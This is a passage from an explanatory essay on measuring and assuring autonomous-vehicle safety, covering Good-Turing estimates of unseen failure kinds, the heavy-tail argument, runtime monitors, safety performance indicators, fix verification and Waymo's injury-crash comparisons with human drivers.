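The passes must also be independent. If they come in groups of ten that share weather and traffic, and each group would succeed or fail together, 50,000 passes provide only as much evidence as 5,000 independent ones. Somebody must also notice each failure. In the model by Popov and colleagues, a hazard the car overlooks can end by itself without an accident, and someone counting only accidents would record it as a success.

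In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) sorted three-second scenes from German highways into categories. They then calculated how many scenes a dataset needs for a 95% chance of containing every known category plus one new category of a given rarity.

| How often the new category occurs | Rule of three | Scenes needed, 64 known categories | Scenes needed, 253 known categories |
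|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenes | 3,000 | 3,853 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 296,292 |

The results are close to those from the rule of three when the new category is the rarest. They are higher when some known categories are rarer, because the dataset must contain those too. The results are approximate because the researchers ran fewer simulations than their method called for.

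Their training set of 9,841 scenes is large enough to reveal a category that occurs about once in 3,300 scenes. But each scene contains only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a mattress on the road could never form its own category, however many scenes they collected.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a fleet has logged 400 surprises, meaning events that its software handled wrongly or that its engineers had not expected. The team sorts them into kinds and finds 60 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

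chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ surprises logged = 60 ÷ 400 = 15%.

We can see why by removing one surprise from the log at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind would be missing from the other 399 only if it had occurred just once, which is true of 60 of the 400 surprises.

*STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, also uses the inverse of this probability as the expected wait for a new kind of surprise. Here the team can expect to see a new kind about once in every seven surprises. If the 400 surprises came from 2 million miles of driving, there was one every 5,000 miles on average, and a new kind should appear about every 33,000 miles. If the team fixed every known kind perfectly, surprises would continue at about 15% of the original rate.

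The estimate depends on how finely the team divides the kinds. If "pushing a handcart" and "pushing a bicycle" are separate kinds, the log will contain more kinds seen once than if both count as "pushing something". *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With finer divisions still, states with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the data.

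They found about the same percentage in hospital records and took this as evidence that the problem is general. But the hospital sample had only 275 admissions, divided by detailed diagnosis, so small groups were likely. The 95% reflects their choice of categories as well as the data. A driving team should fix its categories before counting, preferably grouping surprises by the assumption each one breaks.

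The log must also be a fair sample. If the software reports its own surprises, it will leave out those it didn't recognize, such as a ramp closure it drove straight past. People could find some of these by reviewing randomly chosen stretches of driving. The estimate also doesn't show how dangerous a new kind will be. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each state by its consequences, but the team would have to guess the weight for a kind nobody has seen.

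### New cities, seasons and software versions

Both estimates assume that future driving will resemble the driving in the log. A new city or season can change the mix of situations considerably. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo estimates that human drivers on the kinds of street it serves have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. None of the cities in that comparison gets much snow, so a log from them contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

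A new software version changes how the car responds, even on familiar streets. Cruise's articulated-bus fault and Waymo's school bus failures both began with a new release, so failure-free miles on earlier versions were no evidence about either problem.

After such a change, the team should restart the count for every condition the change could affect. Replaying the old surprises through the new software still tests for known failures, but it can't show which new ones will occur on the road. Monitoring the data for changes helps detect a new mix of situations. But as Pal and colleagues point out, such a monitor can correctly report no change while many rare situations remain poorly covered.

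### The heavy-tail argument

A distribution has a heavy tail if individually rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman (2018) used two imaginary worlds to explain what this could mean for road testing. In both, an unsafe surprise happens once every million miles, and a company tests for a billion miles. The last row of the table adds the Good-Turing estimate for each world.

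| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen during testing | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |
| Chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | Close to 0% | About 99% |

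If there are many kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes improve safety by only 1%. The total number of surprises is about 1,000 whether there are many kinds or few, so a company that tracks only its failure rate can't tell which is the case until the fixes fail to help. It could tell much sooner by sorting its log of surprises by kind.

On a 2018 slide, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", so he was presenting a possibility rather than a measurement. He states the idea more firmly in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, and adds that ordinary things can form rare combinations. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. The car can go once the pedestrian has crossed, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign.

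Published data only partly support the argument. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that most autonomous-vehicle crashes happen in ordinary conditions, which seems to contradict it. Koopman's definition avoids the conflict because he counts anything underrepresented in training as an edge case, however common it is on the road. He concludes that every mistake not caused by an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. That makes the claim nearly impossible to refute with crash data, so it is more useful to test how many distinct kinds of edge cases there are.

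Waymo's six recalls described earlier involved at least 45 events: 16 collisions with gates or chains, 13 cars in freeway construction zones, 12 school bus citations, two collisions with a towed pickup, one with a pole and one entry into a flooded road. Two of the six kinds occurred once, so a crude Good-Turing estimate is 2 ÷ 45, or about 4%. This suggests that repeated failures make up most of the known problem. But the figure is probably too low, because recurring failures are more likely to lead to a recall. Several events also shared one cause, such as the same closure.

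Other research shows that driving has long or heavy tails, but not how dangerous the rare cases are. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits heavy-tailed curves to data on human and automated driving. These curves describe extreme versions of familiar behaviour and do not estimate how many unfamiliar kinds of behaviour there are. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the conditions a car meets as long-tailed and possibly heavy-tailed, but adds that not every rare case is difficult.

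The heavy-tail argument is therefore plausible but unproven for the failures that matter. Companies could test it by publishing how many surprises they log and how many kinds occur only once. Until they do, the argument is still a good reason not to rely on finding every case before release.

### Monitors that check assumptions while driving

A runtime monitor compares an assumption with the car's measurements and triggers a response when they disagree. The limits in these examples are illustrative.

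| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow their predicted paths | An object is over 1 metre from its predicted position and closer to the car's path | Slow down and predict from its measured motion |
| The map is up to date | Cones or closure signs stand where the map shows an open road | Slow down and stay out of the lane |
| A sudden jump in altitude is a sensor error | Twenty rejected readings in a row agree with one another | Check against another sensor or a terrain map |
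| The remote worker's answer is right | The worker answers "no" while the car detects an extended stop arm | Stay stopped and ask a second worker |

A monitor for predicted paths might have helped in Tempe. About 5.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software began predicting that Herzberg would stay still. At her walking speed, she would have been a metre from her predicted position about 0.6 seconds later, 2.5 seconds before braking had to begin. The monitor would have needed a record of her positions separate from the one in Uber's tracker. With position errors of 0.2 metres, as in the earlier tracking example, a one-metre difference would rarely be noise.

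Koopman's 2018 slides describe a general design for such checks, called the doer/checker pair. The doer is the complex software that drives the car. The checker is simpler, conventional software that holds a description of safe conditions and triggers a safety response when the car leaves them. Developers then need the strictest assurance only for the checker. They can keep the checker simple by defining the safe region more narrowly than it really is, but this causes needless interventions.

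The design works best for limits the checker can measure directly, such as the car's own speed, and less well for perception, which Koopman calls a "uniquely difficult assurance challenge". If the checker takes its list of objects from the doer, it will miss whatever the doer missed.

A monitor can also trigger a request for help from a remote worker. According to Koopman's essay, this works only if the car detects when it needs help and the worker understands the situation and has enough time and control to resolve it. Companies also need safeguards against wrong answers. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 200 metres in ten seconds, so it has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives.

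### Counting violations before anyone is hurt

A safety performance indicator is a measured rate tied to a safety claim, with a threshold at which the team must stop relying on that claim. It counts broken assumptions, including those that caused no harm, so it provides evidence much sooner than injury counts do.

A team might claim that its software predicts nearly every object entering the car's lane in time to stop. A violation is any object that enters the lane ahead without such a prediction, whether or not the car hits it. In an invented example, the team accepts one violation per 10,000 miles and the fleet drives 100,000 miles a week, so the team expects at most ten violations a week on average. Random variation will push some weeks above ten even if nothing has changed.

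If a fleet averages ten violations a week and its team sets an alarm at 20, a false alarm would occur about once every five or six years. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in about half of all weeks, so the team would usually know within two weeks. If one violation in 1,000 injures someone, the fleet would have about one injury every two years at the normal rate and one a year at the doubled rate, so injury counts would take years to reveal the change.

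Some violations, such as driving past a school bus with its stop arm out, are too serious for a weekly allowance and should trigger an investigation the first time. Rates are usually best measured per encounter, because school-bus violations per mile will fall during the school holidays whether or not the software has improved.

The count of encounters, like the signs of failure in the assumption records, must not depend on the software under test. Cameras on the buses, driver reports and reviews of randomly chosen recordings can provide a separate count.

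### Verifying a fix

Before testing a fix, the team should define the situation it is meant to handle by what is on the road, not by what the software detects. If a test of Waymo's freeway update covered only the construction zones its cars detected, it would leave out every zone they missed. For school buses, the definition should cover approaches from every angle, including from a side street, as in Atlanta, and buses partly hidden by other vehicles.

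The team then chooses how many encounters to test. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old software drove past 2% of stopped school buses and the target is below 0.2%. By the rule of three, 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the new software meets the target. But a fix with a true failure rate of 0.05%, a quarter of the target, would pass this test only 47% of the time. If the team instead tests 3,900 encounters and allows up to three failures, the same fix would pass about 87% of the time, and a pass would still give 95% confidence. Most of these encounters should be in simulation or on a track, where a failure can't hurt a child.

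Liu and colleagues propose another way to choose the number of cases. They assume that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones, and that this range of similar cases is smaller when the test is harder. Testers continue until the ranges around the passed cases cover enough of the possible cases. In their example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within a covered range to zero. This is optimistic, because most of the open autopilots described in the previous section could pass a hard case and fail an easier one.

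A fix can also cause new failures. A car that now waits for every school bus may block an ambulance, stop for parked buses with their signals off, or be hit from behind more often. Before release, the team should list the problems that the fix might make more common and record their current rates. After release, it should compare the new rates with the old ones on similar streets and at similar times of year, and rerun the cases that the old version passed.

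Retraining may not remove the original failure. Koopman cites a report in *Wired* that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes learned bad behavior hard to remove. NHTSA is still reviewing Waymo's school bus remedy, and it is safest to treat a fix as unproven until the failure rate per encounter has fallen.

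### Lower injury rates and remaining gaps

Despite failures like these, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable streets, according to company figures covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
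| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo adjusts human crash rates for where its cars drive and counts its own crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human rate for all injuries to allow for unreported crashes, which makes that comparison more favourable to Waymo. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way. Anyone can check the crash counts against the reports Waymo files with NHTSA.

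*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's crash comparison and covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's newer totals use the same methods, but reviewers have not assessed each update.

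Insurance claims provide a partial check, though Waymo took part in that research too. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars. This helps answer a question from Koopman (2024) about which drivers and vehicles belong in the benchmark. He noted that 28% of US road deaths involve impaired driving and that a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times more safely than a 16-year-old. Waymo acknowledges that it has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how far they drive. Its figures therefore show an improvement on current traffic but not whether Waymo is safer than a careful human driver.

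The comparison also leaves out much of what went wrong in the recalls. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars entered construction zones. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so driving past a school bus or into a flooded lane doesn't appear unless there is a collision. It also combines many software versions, so a dangerous new release would have little effect on the total at first.

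Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Koopman's 2018 slides use the example of a critical accident once every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without such an accident to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo has driven less than that, and it says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

An aggregate crash rate does put an upper bound on the harm that all the gaps together have caused so far. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes on these streets, or 0.67 per million miles, against about 1,023 expected from human drivers. The 182 already include any injury crashes caused by unmodelled cases. There is also no sign that the cars have shifted the danger to people outside them, since they were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

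But a serious fault may barely change the same total. If one unmodelled case had caused ten more injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Judging whether the car will stop for the next school bus requires a failure rate per encounter, because such encounters make up too little of its driving for failures to noticeably change a rate per million miles.

Critics also dispute what a good average safety record can justify. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a net reduction in harm only a starting point. His other criteria include whether a company's vehicles drive negligently or shift risk from one group to another. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that safety for driverless vehicles in an open world must mean more than reducing the risk from hazards already identified. A critic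 quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, compares defending the vehicles with statistics to a drug company excusing deaths in a cancer trial because the patients would have died of cancer anyway.

The comparison with a drug trial is only partly fair, because Waymo's figures suggest that its cars prevent injuries overall, and withdrawing them would expose some people to the higher risk of human driving again. This is a strong reason not to ground the whole fleet over every gap, but it does little to justify leaving a known gap open. A company can usually keep most of the benefit by keeping its cars away from the affected roads or conditions while it works on a fix.
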